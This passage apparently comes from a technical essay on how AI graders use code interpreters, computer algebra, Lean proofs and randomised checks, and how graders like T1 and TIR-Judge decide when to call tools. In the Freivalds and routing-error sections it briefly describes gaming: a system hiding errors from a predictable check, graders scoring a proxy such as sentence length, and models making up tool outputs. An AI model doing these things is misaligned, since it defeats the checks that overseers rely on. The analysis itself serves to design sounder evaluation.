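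If nobody knows how long a program needs, the grader can try limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, restarting the program each time. For a program that needs t seconds, with t at least 1, the runs take less than 3t seconds in total. This method eventually confirms that a program stops if it does, but it can never confirm that a program runs forever.

Whether a timeout counts as a failure depends on the specification. If the user asked for a program that processes 100,000 records in under two seconds, taking longer is a failure. If the user set no time limit, a timeout shows only that the program needs more time than it got. A limit in seconds also gives less consistent results than a limit in steps, because the same program may finish in 9.8 seconds on an idle computer and take more than ten on a busy one.

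### Testing a program

A test suite is a finite list of inputs, each with a required result. Running it is a batch of interpreter queries that settles whether the program produces all those results. A test is valid if the specification requires the result it lists. One wrong output on a valid test proves the program incorrect, and the input is a certificate of the error because anyone can rerun the program on it. Passing every test proves only that the program is correct on those inputs.

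The following function is supposed to decide whether a positive whole number is prime:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n == 2 or pow(2, n - 1, n) == 1
```

The second condition computes the remainder when 2ⁿ⁻¹ is divided by n. This remainder is 1 for every odd prime, and the function treats any n with remainder 1 as prime. It gives the right result for every n from 1 to 340, so it would pass a suite that tested all 340 values. But it returns `True` for 341, which is 11 × 31. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, dividing 2¹⁰ by 341 leaves remainder 1, and so does dividing 2³⁴⁰, which is (2¹⁰)³⁴.

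Random tests would probably miss this error as well. The function is wrong for only 245 numbers below a million, so 1,000 random tests from that range would all pass about 78% of the time.

Testing a program on a longer list of inputs cannot show that it is correct on all inputs, because a program can return the required result on every listed input and a wrong one elsewhere. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether a program sorts every list. The same is true of any other property of what a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none does. It can still be possible to prove that a particular program sorts every list, and a proof assistant can check such a proof.

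A finite set of tests can prove a function correct if it covers every possible input, or if the grader already knows enough about the function's form. A function of two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a test suite can cover them all. If the grader knows that a function and its specification are both polynomials of degree at most 3, agreement at four different points proves that they are identical, because two different polynomials of degree at most 3 can agree at no more than three points. The grader has to learn the degree some other way, such as by reading the code, since the four tests cannot establish it.

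### Comparing formulas

Graders often use a computer algebra system to check whether a candidate formula equals a reference formula, usually by subtracting one from the other and testing whether the difference is zero. For polynomials with exact coefficients, the system can always determine this by expanding the difference and collecting like terms. The polynomials are identical exactly when every coefficient cancels, so the result proves either that they are equal or that they are not.

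However, expanding a formula can take a lot of computation. The product (x₁+1)(x₂+1)…(x₃₀+1) fits on one line but expands to 2³⁰ terms, more than a billion. A faster test substitutes random numbers for the variables in the difference between the two formulas. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if a nonzero polynomial has total degree d, and each variable gets an independent random value from a set of S numbers, the result is zero with probability at most d/S. For degree 30 and a set of three million numbers, that is at most 1 in 100,000, and a second independent round reduces it to 1 in 10 billion. A nonzero value proves that the formulas differ, provided the arithmetic is exact, but a zero is only strong evidence that they are identical.

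This works because a nonzero polynomial of low degree is nonzero at most points. Logical formulas lack this property. A formula with 30 variables may be true for just one of its 2³⁰ assignments, which random sampling would almost certainly miss. Lance Fortnow draws the same contrast in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Randomised algorithms can test in polynomial time whether an arithmetic circuit of polynomial degree computes a nonzero polynomial, but the corresponding question for quite simple logical circuits is NP-complete, or as hard as any problem in NP. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) still treats the existence of a fast test for nonzero polynomials without randomness as a hypothesis.

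#### Richardson's theorem

No such test exists for formulas in general. In 1968, Daniel Richardson studied expressions built from a variable x, rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, the exponential function, sine and absolute value. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all x. *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025), a history of the field, says the use of absolute value made the result somewhat controversial. Without it, the theorem shows only that no algorithm can decide whether an expression is ever negative.

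A later version of the argument, with several variables, is easy to outline. It starts from a polynomial equation P(x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 with integer coefficients. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in integers. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer, the sum

P² + sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₖ)

is zero at integer solutions and positive everywhere else. Multiplying its terms by suitably large factors gives a function F that is zero at any integer solution, but is at least 1 everywhere if the equation has no such solution. The expression |F − 1| − (F − 1) is zero where F is at least 1 and positive where F is smaller. It is therefore zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no integer solution, and a complete zero test would decide something that no algorithm can.

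Therefore, no computer algebra system can simplify every expression that equals zero to the symbol 0. Typical homework answers may still be easy to compare, because the expressions in the theorem's proof encode arbitrary equations in integers, which the answer to a calculus exercise rarely does.

Integration has a similar limit. Differentiation is mechanical, so a grader can check a proposed antiderivative by differentiating it and testing whether the result minus the original function is zero. This zero test is usually easy. It is harder to check a claim that a function has no elementary antiderivative, meaning one built from operations such as powers, exponentials, logarithms and sines. *Undecidable problems* (2012) uses Richardson's construction to show that no algorithm can decide whether one exists once expressions may include absolute values. So if a system returns an integral unevaluated,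 the grader cannot conclude that it has no elementary antiderivative.

#### Why a failed simplification is not a refutation

A grader can check whether two formulas are equal by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the result. A simplifier applies a finite set of rules and stops when it finds no further improvement. If something other than 0 remains, the formulas may differ, or the simplifier may lack the right rule. For example, log(√2 + √3) / log(5 + 2√6) equals ½, because squaring √2 + √3 gives 5 + 2√6. Johansson (2020), in *Calcium*, reports that SymPy, a Python library for computer algebra, failed to simplify this expression. A grader that subtracted ½ and took the remaining formula as proof of a difference would have rejected a correct answer.

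To prove that two formulas differ, the grader can evaluate both at one point. If the reference is 2 sin x and the candidate is sin 2x, then at x = 1 the values are about 1.683 and 0.909, a gap too large to be rounding error.

Close agreement is less informative. Johansson gives the example of e^(π√163), which differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than 10⁻¹². Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it cannot distinguish these two numbers, which agree to almost 30.

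Johansson's library, also called Calcium, deals with this by returning "True", "False" or "Unknown" when it tests whether a number is zero. It first tries to reduce the number to zero with algebraic relations it has already proved. It then computes an interval that certainly contains the number, and returns "False" if the interval excludes zero. If both steps fail, it searches for new relations, tries to prove them, and repeats the process at higher precision, for instance from 64 bits up to 4,096. The interval for a nonzero number eventually becomes narrow enough to exclude zero, but if the number is zero, every interval contains zero, so only a proof can show that it is zero.

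Such constants contain no variable, so they raise a different problem from Richardson's. *Identity Testing for Radical Expressions* (2022) considers numbers built from rationals by addition, multiplication and exponentiation. An algorithm can decide whether such a number is zero if Schanuel's conjecture about exponentials is true, but as of 2022 nobody knew an algorithm that works without that assumption. Richardson also gave a procedure for such numbers, and *What is a closed-form number?* notes that the procedure's answer is correct whenever it stops. A grader that uses this procedure might therefore wait forever, but it would not get a wrong answer.

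Widely used computer algebra systems have several equality tests, and a grader that confuses them will misread the replies. Brown University's *SymPy's Architecture* explains that SymPy's `==` operator compares the structure of two expressions, so it returns `False` for (x+1)² and x²+2x+1. SymPy's `equals()` method simplifies and then tries numerical values. Smith (2012), in *what does Equal and == do in sympy*, warns that `equals()` may return `None` when an expression is zero but does not simplify to zero. A result of `True` is not a proof, because random numerical tests cannot prove equality, as SymPy developer Aaron Meurer explains in *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy*.

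Mathematica's `Equal` leaves a comparison unevaluated if it cannot decide. Wolfram, the company behind Mathematica, gives the example of

erf(log 4 + 2 log sin(π/8)) − erf(log(2 − √2))

where erf is the error function from statistics. The two arguments are equal by the half-angle formula, so the difference is zero. `Equal` does not find this, while another function, `PossibleZeroQ`, returns `True` with a warning that it has not rigorously established the result. The warning matters, because Wolfram also documents that the numerical methods in `PossibleZeroQ` can mistake a nonzero number for zero.

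Even when a symbolic tool correctly confirms that two formulas are equal, the grader may still have something to check. In an example from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, the function `isAlways` returns "true" for x + 1 = (x² + 2x + 1)/(x + 1). The two sides are algebraically equivalent, but the right-hand side is 0/0 at x = −1. If the task was to find where a function is defined, the grader has to notice that the two formulas are not interchangeable.

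### Checking a proof and searching for one

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean settles whether a given proof of a formal statement is valid. If Lean accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use, but the grader must still judge whether it matches the original claim. A rejection shows only that Lean could not accept this text as a proof. The statement may still be true, and the proof may only lack one step or contain a misspelled name.

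Checking even a very large proof requires no insight into it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) examines OpenAI's Lean proof about the speed of matrix multiplication. The auditors rebuilt the proof and ran two separate checking programs, one in C++ and one in Rust, on its 95,910 declarations, and both programs accepted it. The auditors also checked whether the proof relied on hidden assumptions. A grader must do the same, because a proof that adds a convenient axiom can establish anything.

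A short proof can take a long time to check. Lean lets a proof appeal to a computation, so the proof of "every even number from 4 to 1,000,000 is the sum of two primes" can be just `by decide`. This tells Lean to construct a procedure that tests the statement, run it, and accept the statement if the procedure returns "true". Replacing 1,000,000 with 1,000,000,000,000 adds six digits to the statement and multiplies the number of cases by a million. The binary time limit has the same effect, since a few more digits in the query can require far more work. In practice Lean would hit a resource limit and report an error, which would leave the statement neither proved nor disproved. The proof could instead spell out the steps, but then it would be long.

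Finding a proof is a different problem from checking one. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 50 characters. A program could search for a proof of a statement by checking every text in order of length. It would eventually find a proof if one existed, but otherwise it would never stop, and no algorithm can decide in general which statements have proofs. Limiting the length of the proof makes the problem finite. For proofs that spell out every step, the question "is there a proof of at most n symbols?" is in NP when n is written in unary, because the proof itself is the certificate.

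A failed search for a proof therefore does not refute a statement. Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, but Lean users had no complete formal version until September 2026, when Anthropic announced one. Hales reports that AI produced its 13 million lines in 11 days. Before then, a grader that rejected the theorem because it could not find a Lean proof would have rejected a true claim.

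Some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation. One is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory cannot settle it, if they are consistent, and neither can the somewhat stronger axioms that correspond to Lean's logic. To use Lean to reject a mathematical claim, a grader therefore needs a proof of the claim's negation, such as a verified counterexample.

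### Certificates and random checks

The trusted part of a grader is the software whose correctness the verdict relies on without further checking. A certificate can make this part much smaller. Suppose a candidate answer gives the factorisation

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

A program that tried primes in order would need more than ten million divisions to find the smaller factor. Checking the answer by the school method means multiplying a 9-digit number by a 12-digit number, which takes 108 one-digit products and some additions. The grader's check relies only on correct multiplication, so it works no matter which program found the factors or how reliable that program is.

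The multiplication shows that the two factors produce the large number. Since both factors are greater than 1, the number is not prime. A grader that didn't check that both are greater than 1 would also accept 1 × 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. If the user asked for a prime factorisation, the grader still has to check that both factors are prime.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and AI may soon find a fast algorithm for it. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects some of the algorithms AI discovers to break cryptosystems now in use, and a fast factoring algorithm would break several. Such an algorithm would also reduce the time a certificate saves, but the grader could still check the factors without trusting the algorithm.

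A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer. The best ones have certificates for both "yes" and "no". For a system of linear equations, the values of the unknowns certify that a solution exists. If the equations are x + y = 2 and 2x + 2y = 5, the instruction "double the first equation and subtract the second" can certify that none exists, because it gives 0 = −1. A grader can check either certificate with a little arithmetic. If the solver printed only "no solution", the grader couldn't tell from that message whether the system had no solution or the solver had a fault.

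Program checking, a related method, tests the output of a particular run without proving that the program is right in general. It does not always need a certificate. Freivalds' algorithm, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, checks whether an n × n matrix C is the product of two others, A and B. It chooses a column r of n random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. The two always agree if C is correct, and differ with probability at least ½ if it is wrong.

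For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a candidate answer C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), Br is (5, 7), and A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), which proves that C is wrong. Two of the four possible choices of r, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

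The bound of ½ holds for every wrong matrix. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is d·rⱼ plus a sum s that does not depend on rⱼ, so it equals s if rⱼ is 0 and s + d if rⱼ is 1. At most one of these values can be zero, and rⱼ is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, so entry i is zero with probability at most ½. A wrong matrix therefore passes k rounds with independent choices of r with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after twenty rounds.

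Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion products of entries. A round of Freivalds' algorithm multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes at most three million products, so twenty rounds take at most 60 million. For large enough matrices, a round takes fewer operations than any possible method of computing the product. Aaronson reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the number of operations in the best method grows roughly as n^(9/4), whereas the number in a round is proportional to n². *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method that achieves this exponent.

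The guarantee holds only if r is chosen at random. If a grader always used r = (1, 0), a system that had learned this could put errors in the second column of every 2 × 2 matrix and never fail the check. The same problem may arise if the neural network generates the digits of r itself, because language models tend to produce some digits more often than others. The query should therefore call a random number generator. The matrices also need exact entries, since rounding errors could make A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when the product is correct.

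The table assumes that each tool works correctly and received the input the grader intended.

| Tool | Question settled | Meaning of yes | Meaning of no | Left to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Does this program give this output on this input within t steps? | It does. | It gave another output or did not finish in time. | Write a program whose output bears on the claim, and choose t. |
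| Test suite | Does the program pass every listed test? | It is right on the listed inputs. | A wrong output on a valid test refutes the program. A timeout does so only if the specification sets a time limit. | Choose valid tests and judge the inputs they leave out. |
| Computer algebra, polynomials | Are these two polynomials identical? | They are identical if the system expanded them. After a random test, this is very likely. | They differ. | Extract the right formulas from the candidate answer. |
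| Computer algebra, general expressions | Can the system reduce the difference to zero? | They are equal if every step was exact and its conditions hold. | Nothing, unless a calculation with error bounds excludes zero. | Check conditions such as nonzero denominators, and try another method if the result is unknown. |
| Proof assistant | Is this a valid proof of this formal statement? | The statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use. | Lean did not accept this text as a proof. The statement may still be true. | Supply a proof and match the statement to the claim. |
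| Freivalds' algorithm | Do A(Br) and Cr agree for k random choices of r? | C is probably the product. A wrong C passes with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. | C is not the product. | Use exact entries and independent random choices. |

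## Choosing when to call a tool

A tool can settle only the checks that the grader sends it. With fixed routing, a developer decides in advance which candidate answers go to which tool. With learned routing, the neural network makes that choice for each candidate answer, and training rewards it for choosing well.

Many graders fall between the two. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called VerifiAgent follows a fixed rule, picking a tool by the type of reasoning in the answer. OpenReward and TALE work in text by default and search for documents only when the evidence so far is too weak for a verdict. In other graders, the output of one call determines the next.

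### Fixed routing with a veto

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) built a system in which a small language model checks each of its own solutions with a tool and then selects the best. The model first writes a query, such as a short Python program. The tool runs it, and the model extracts a yes or no from the output. The system discards any solution that gets a no. The same small model, fine-tuned as a reward model, then scores the remaining solutions.

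For a problem x and N sampled solutions, the system selects

y* = the y in {y₁, …, y_N} with the highest f(x, y) × r(x, y)

where r is the reward model's score and f is 0 or 1. To get f, the model π samples a query c₁ and then, after the tool T has run it, a reading c₂:

c₁ ~ π(· | x, y),  c₂ ~ π(· | T(c₁), x, y),  f(x, y) = c₂

Because f multiplies the score, a solution with f = 0 scores 0 no matter how high r is. The method is simpler for mathematics, since the program prints True or False and the system uses the result as f.

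One example in the paper is about sheep. Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The total is 20 + 80 + 160 = 260, but the candidate answer is 250. The text-only verifier approves every step, while the tool-based verifier rejects the solution.

#### The memorisation theorem

Kang and colleagues also argue that a tool reduces how much a small network has to memorise. In their model task, a grader must decide whether a + b = c, where a and b run from 0 to M−1 and c from 0 to 2M−2. For M = 1,000 there are almost two billion such triples. They measure memorisation by the mutual information between the training examples and the trained weights, which is roughly how many bits of information about the examples the weights contain. They state that any learning algorithm with close to the lowest possible error must memorise an amount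 of order M³ without a tool, but doesn't need to memorise anything if it has a tool that checks the sum.

The proof of the second part assumes that f(a, b, c) equals 1 exactly when a + b = c. The grader then makes no errors regardless of its training examples, so its weights need not contain any information about them.

That assumption covers writing the query and reading the reply, as well as the tool. A model that typed 273 instead of 237, or read "False" as a yes, would violate it. The theorem therefore does not show how hard it is to learn to write queries and read replies, which is all the network has left to do.

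The M³ result has a problem too, because it treats every triple as a separate fact, although addition follows a short rule. A training procedure that always produced the same weights, which carry out column addition, would make no errors and memorise nothing about its examples, even without a tool. So the theorem compares a text-only learner that starts out unable to add with a tool user that can already call the tool. Kang and colleagues do call the setting idealised. The argument seems better suited to facts that no rule generates, such as the dates of battles.

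Still, small models have trouble with arithmetic. When Llama-3.2-1B checked sums of three-digit numbers, its accuracy fell as the sums grew from three numbers to ten, and letting it write code prevented most of the decline.

#### Results

Llama-3.2-1B, using the tool and a reward model to choose among up to 64 of its own solutions, beat a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Kang and colleagues also added the 1B tool stage to text-based graders of three sizes. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 5.2 percentage points with the 1B grader, 4.2 with the 3B and 4.0 with the 8B. The 1B grader with the tool did better than the 8B grader without it. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the gains were 2.7, 2.0 and 1.5 points.

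With the tool, accuracy fell in geometry and on the hardest of the five difficulty levels. Fixed routing may be part of the reason, because it sends every geometry solution to a Python check even when Python cannot test the solution's main step.

A veto also removes some correct solutions, which the system cannot restore. By another theorem in the paper, selection improves as the verifier recognises more wrong answers, provided that the share of correct answers it recognises stays fixed. Take two solutions, each correct with probability ½. If the verifier rejects a wrong one with probability p and accepts a correct one with probability q, the system selects a correct solution with probability ½ + (p + q − 1)/4, breaking ties at random. A veto that raises p by 0.1 and lowers q by 0.1 therefore does not change this probability.

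For questions that depend on knowledge, the tool retrieves three Wikipedia documents instead of running code. On history questions, Llama-3.2-1B got 27.3% right with the reward model alone, 32.7% with retrieved documents, and 38.7% with documents GPT-4o wrote for the purpose. The routing was the same in both tool conditions, so the quality of the documents made the difference, although GPT-4o's documents presumably included some of its own knowledge.

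### Learned routing in TIR-Judge

TIR-Judge, the Python-using grader that miscounted neither the poem nor the letters, leaves the decision to the network. At each turn of its loop of reasoning, code and output, the network can write another script or give its verdict. Xu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kind of output that earns a high reward. The reward for a run is

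R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × [R_t = 1 and R_f = 1])

where the square bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. R_c is 1 if the verdict agrees with the known preference. R_t is 1 if every script ran without errors and the run made at most three calls. R_f is 1 if the output has the required format. A correct verdict thus earns 1 if everything else is in order and 0.1 if anything is not, and a wrong verdict earns 0.

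Xu and colleagues added a rule to discourage needless calls. On prompts about safety and general helpfulness, R_f can be 1 only if the grader used no tool. Those categories supply 5,000 of the 26,361 training examples, so part of this learned system is fixed routing. The rule applies by prompt category, regardless of what the user asked for. If a helpfulness prompt asks for a reply of under 100 words, a grader that counts the words in Python and reaches the right verdict receives 0.1, while one that guesses correctly receives 1.

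On the other prompts, the reward favours a call only if the call makes a good outcome more likely. For example, suppose a grader is right 80% of the time using text alone and 90% of the time with Python, but 15% of its Python runs contain a code error, whether or not the verdict is right. Its expected reward with Python is 0.9 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.1), or about 0.78, which is less than 0.80. Training would push it towards text even though Python gives more correct verdicts. If only 5% of runs contained an error, the expected reward would be about 0.86 and training would favour Python. A grader therefore has to write reliable code before training on this reward can lead it to call the tool whenever the tool helps.

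TIR-Judge has two versions. TIR-Judge-Distill starts from about 10,000 successful runs by a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. TIR-Judge-Zero instead alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on its own successful runs. The fine-tuning data includes only one successful run per prompt, preferably the shortest or the one with the fewest calls. This makes the grader faster, but it can mean discarding a run that checked its answer in favor of one that guessed correctly.

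#### What training changed

PPE Correctness is a benchmark of responses known to be right or wrong, drawn from five sources. One of them, IFEval, has instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. The last column of the table uses pairwise grading, in which the grader sees two responses together and picks one. The other columns use pointwise grading, in which it scores each response separately.

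| Grader | Average | MATH | IFEval | Pairwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 61.1 | 64.2 | 57.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with Python, no further training | 56.7 | 72.4 | 34.0 | 65.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 70.3 | 88.0 | 77.8 | 75.7 |

Giving the untrained model Python lowered its pointwise average by 4.4 points, entirely because of IFEval. On the other four sources, the average was 62.1 without Python and 62.4 with it.

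IFEval is an odd exception, since its instructions suit Python so well. Its score of 34.0 is also below the 50 that a grader would get by giving every response the same score, because ties count as half right. Xu and colleagues blame the base model's weak code generation, but its syntax and format errors together come to less than 6%, which seems too few to explain a fall of 23 points. Probably many scripts ran without errors but tested the wrong thing, or many runs ended without a usable score.

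Larger models may need less training. With a code tool and no further training, Gemini-2.5-Flash improved from 61.9 to 67.1 on the pointwise average, but its pairwise accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench, fell from 93.4 to 90.1. Xu et al. attribute such declines to a limit on turns, since the model sometimes made too many calls and failed to finish properly. You et al. also found uneven gains in a three-benchmark comparison of five graders that carry out explicit checks.

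The rise from 56.7 to 70.3 does not isolate the tool's effect, because TIR-Judge-Zero was also trained to grade. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained text-only graders, which could not run code, on the same data. The graders with Python were more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only graders did slightly better on chat and safety.

Graders trained only on chat or only on reasoning transferred poorly to other tasks, and training on both worked better. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on only one kind of prompt included too few examples that call for a tool.

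### Learning from the decision as well as the verdict

TIR-Judge learns mainly from whether the final verdict was right, which is an imprecise signal of when to call a tool. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) points out that the outcome of a search agent's run does not always show whether its decisions to search were appropriate. Its method therefore estimates, at each intermediate state, whether the model can proceed without a search. It bases the estimate on the model's uncertainty about the text it is producing, and rewards the decision to search or not accordingly. Accuracy generally falls as this uncertainty rises, but confident mistakes would be a problem for a grader, because a model that was sure of a wrong count would be rewarded for not checking it.

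*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) describes AutoTool, a method for training models that reason about images and text. AutoTool produces complete runs with the tool on and with it off, and rewards those that reach the correct answer. A developer could train a grader the same way, by having it judge each candidate answer both with and without tools.

Access to a tool can also lower a model's score when the model makes no calls. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models Python for hard competition problems. Qwen3-30B-Thinking fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, although it averaged 0.00 calls per run. The 4B version fell from 54.3% to 50.3% with 0.07 calls per run. A call log would not reveal this effect, so a developer should compare the grader with a version that was never offered the tool.

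Cheng and colleagues got better results when they trained a model on problems that a stronger one solved much more often with Python than without. The trained 4B model got 75.0% right on one competition set, compared with 69.6% after training on random problems. But training only on runs with tools lowered its text-only accuracy from 54.3% to 34.1%, because the model wrote programs in its reasoning and made up their outputs. Adding text-only runs to the training data brought that accuracy back up to 49.0%.

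Knowing when to stop calling a tool is a separate skill. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), search agents correctly judged the results from a failing source useless at least 97% of the time but usually kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B gave an answer on only 1 of 292 questions. The agents stopped in line with their own judgements across all models only when the surrounding software enforced it. These agents were looking for answers, not grading them, but the result is a good reason to enforce a grader's call limit in software instead of relying on training or instructions.

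### Routing errors and how they appear in logs

A missing call is the hardest routing error to find, because it leaves no entry in the log. A developer can look for verdicts whose reasoning states a count, a sum or a quotation with no call before it. The developer should use the tool's own record to check whether a call took place, since models can make up outputs. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026) gives a language model a rubric for scoring each logged call on whether the agent should have called a tool at that point and, if so, whether it chose the right one. This can reveal needless calls but not missing ones, because the model scores only calls that were made. To estimate how common missing calls are, a developer can rerun a sample of verdicts with a forced call and count how many change.

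When a grader chooses the wrong tool, the log may show no error because the call succeeds. The mistake is visible when the tool's reply could not have settled the claim. For instance, the grader might check ten numerical examples and then give a verdict on a statement about all whole numbers, or run a web search when it needed a calculation.

A grader can also check an easy part of the candidate answer and leave the decisive part unchecked. The log then contains successful calls and a confident verdict, and the gap appears only when someone matches each call to a step in the answer. Cheng and colleagues show a similar error in a solver. Qwen3-30B-Thinking worked out a count by hand and got 2420/32, or 75.625, although a count has to be a whole number. It made a single call at the end, using code with the same faulty assumptions. Integer division dropped the fraction, and the model answered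 75 instead of the correct 88.

Finally, a grader may score a measurable property instead of quality. When asked whether an explanation is clear, for example, it might compute the average sentence length and score that. Its logged reasoning then cites little except numbers, and its scores across many answers rise and fall with the measurement. A developer can test for this by changing the property without improving the answer, such as by splitting sentences at random. This error might explain why graders with Python did slightly worse on chat, but Xu and colleagues did not test that explanation in their comparison. Errors in the checks, such as a script with the wrong word limit, are a separate problem.

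### A proof with a calculation and an informal step

Suppose a user asks for a proof that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, the sum of 1/n² over all positive whole numbers n, is less than 1.65. The candidate answer argues as follows:

1. The first 1,000 terms add up to less than 1.644.
2. Every later term is less than one millionth.
3. The later terms are so small that together they add less than 0.006.
4. The whole sum is therefore less than 1.644 + 0.006 = 1.65.

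All four conclusions are true, but the reason in step 3 is invalid because there are infinitely many later terms. In the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, every term after the millionth is also less than one millionth, but they add up to more than any number you choose. A valid argument would use the inequality 1/n² < 1/(n−1) − 1/n for n ≥ 2. When we add these differences from n = 1,001 onwards, everything cancels except 1/1,000, so the later terms add less than 0.001.

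Python can settle step 1 exactly, without rounding:

```python
from fractions import Fraction
total = sum(Fraction(1, n * n) for n in range(1, 1001))
print(total < Fraction(1644, 1000))
```

This prints `True`. The other steps need different treatment.

| Step | Suitable tool | What the tool covers | Left to the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sum of the first 1,000 terms | Python with exact fractions | The whole step | Copy the formula, the range and the limit correctly |
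| 2. Size of each later term | Computer algebra or Lean | The whole step | State the inequality for every n above 1,000 |
| 3. Sum of all later terms | Lean, if someone supplies a proof | Whether the bound is true | Judge whether the candidate's reason supports the bound |
| 4. Final addition | Python | The arithmetic | Check that steps 1 and 3 together cover every term |

A grader that called Python for steps 1 and 4 would log two successful calls without checking the step that fails. If it tested step 3 by summing the first million terms, it would get about 1.644933, which is below 1.65 but omits infinitely many terms. In a system like T1, a program that tested only the calculation would print True, and the reward model would have to detect the gap.

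A Lean proof of the bound in step 3 would not justify passing the candidate answer either, because it would establish the bound by an argument the candidate never gave. The user asked for a proof, so the grader should fail the answer. If the user had asked only whether the sum is less than 1.65, the grader should pass it.

Routing each step separately makes such gaps easier to see. You et al. describe AgentV-RL, which splits a solution into small claims and verifies each one, and TIM-PRM, which decides whether each step needs vision, outside knowledge or logic. The result still depends on how the network divides the text. If it treated steps 2 and 3 as one claim about small terms, it could confirm that each term is small and never examine their sum.

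## Translating a claim into a formal statement

A grader must write a claim as a formal statement before sending it to Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement. The neural network or a person must compare the statement with the original claim.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

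According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a mistaken formal version. With the variables renamed, it is:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ differs from zⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still compiles it. The code only defines the statement, so compiling it shows that the statement is well-formed, not that it is true.

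A grader can find the fault by looking up the range of each variable and trying the smallest values. Lean can then confirm that the statement is false:

```lean
example : ¬ Fermat := fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

This proof assumes the statement, applies it to x = y = z = 0 and n = 3, and derives a contradiction. The two `norm_num` commands check that 3 ≥ 3 and that 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

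Requiring only z to be positive would not repair the statement, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Both x and y have to be positive, and then any z that solved the equation would be positive too:

```lean
def FermatRepaired : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → n ≥ 3 → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

No correct proof of the mistaken version exists, so a grader that used it would reject every proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is harder to notice. If the grader wrote n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3, Lean would accept a proof of that one case, which mathematicians have known since the 18th century. The grader might then pass a candidate answer that proves only that case.

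Default values can also make a formal statement wrong. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, often assigns a value to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Division by zero gives 0, and so does an infinite sum that does not converge. As a result, Lean can prove that the sum of 1/n over all natural numbers is less than 1.65, although 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A grader that translates a claim about an infinite sum should also require a proof that the sum converges.

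### The Lean code behind OpenAI's papers

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced on 6 October 2026 the release of a large set of results from an internal model, which the Xena post counts as 722 papers. Lean code came with 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of those (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Some of the code proves only intermediate results, and the post suggests that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formalisations.

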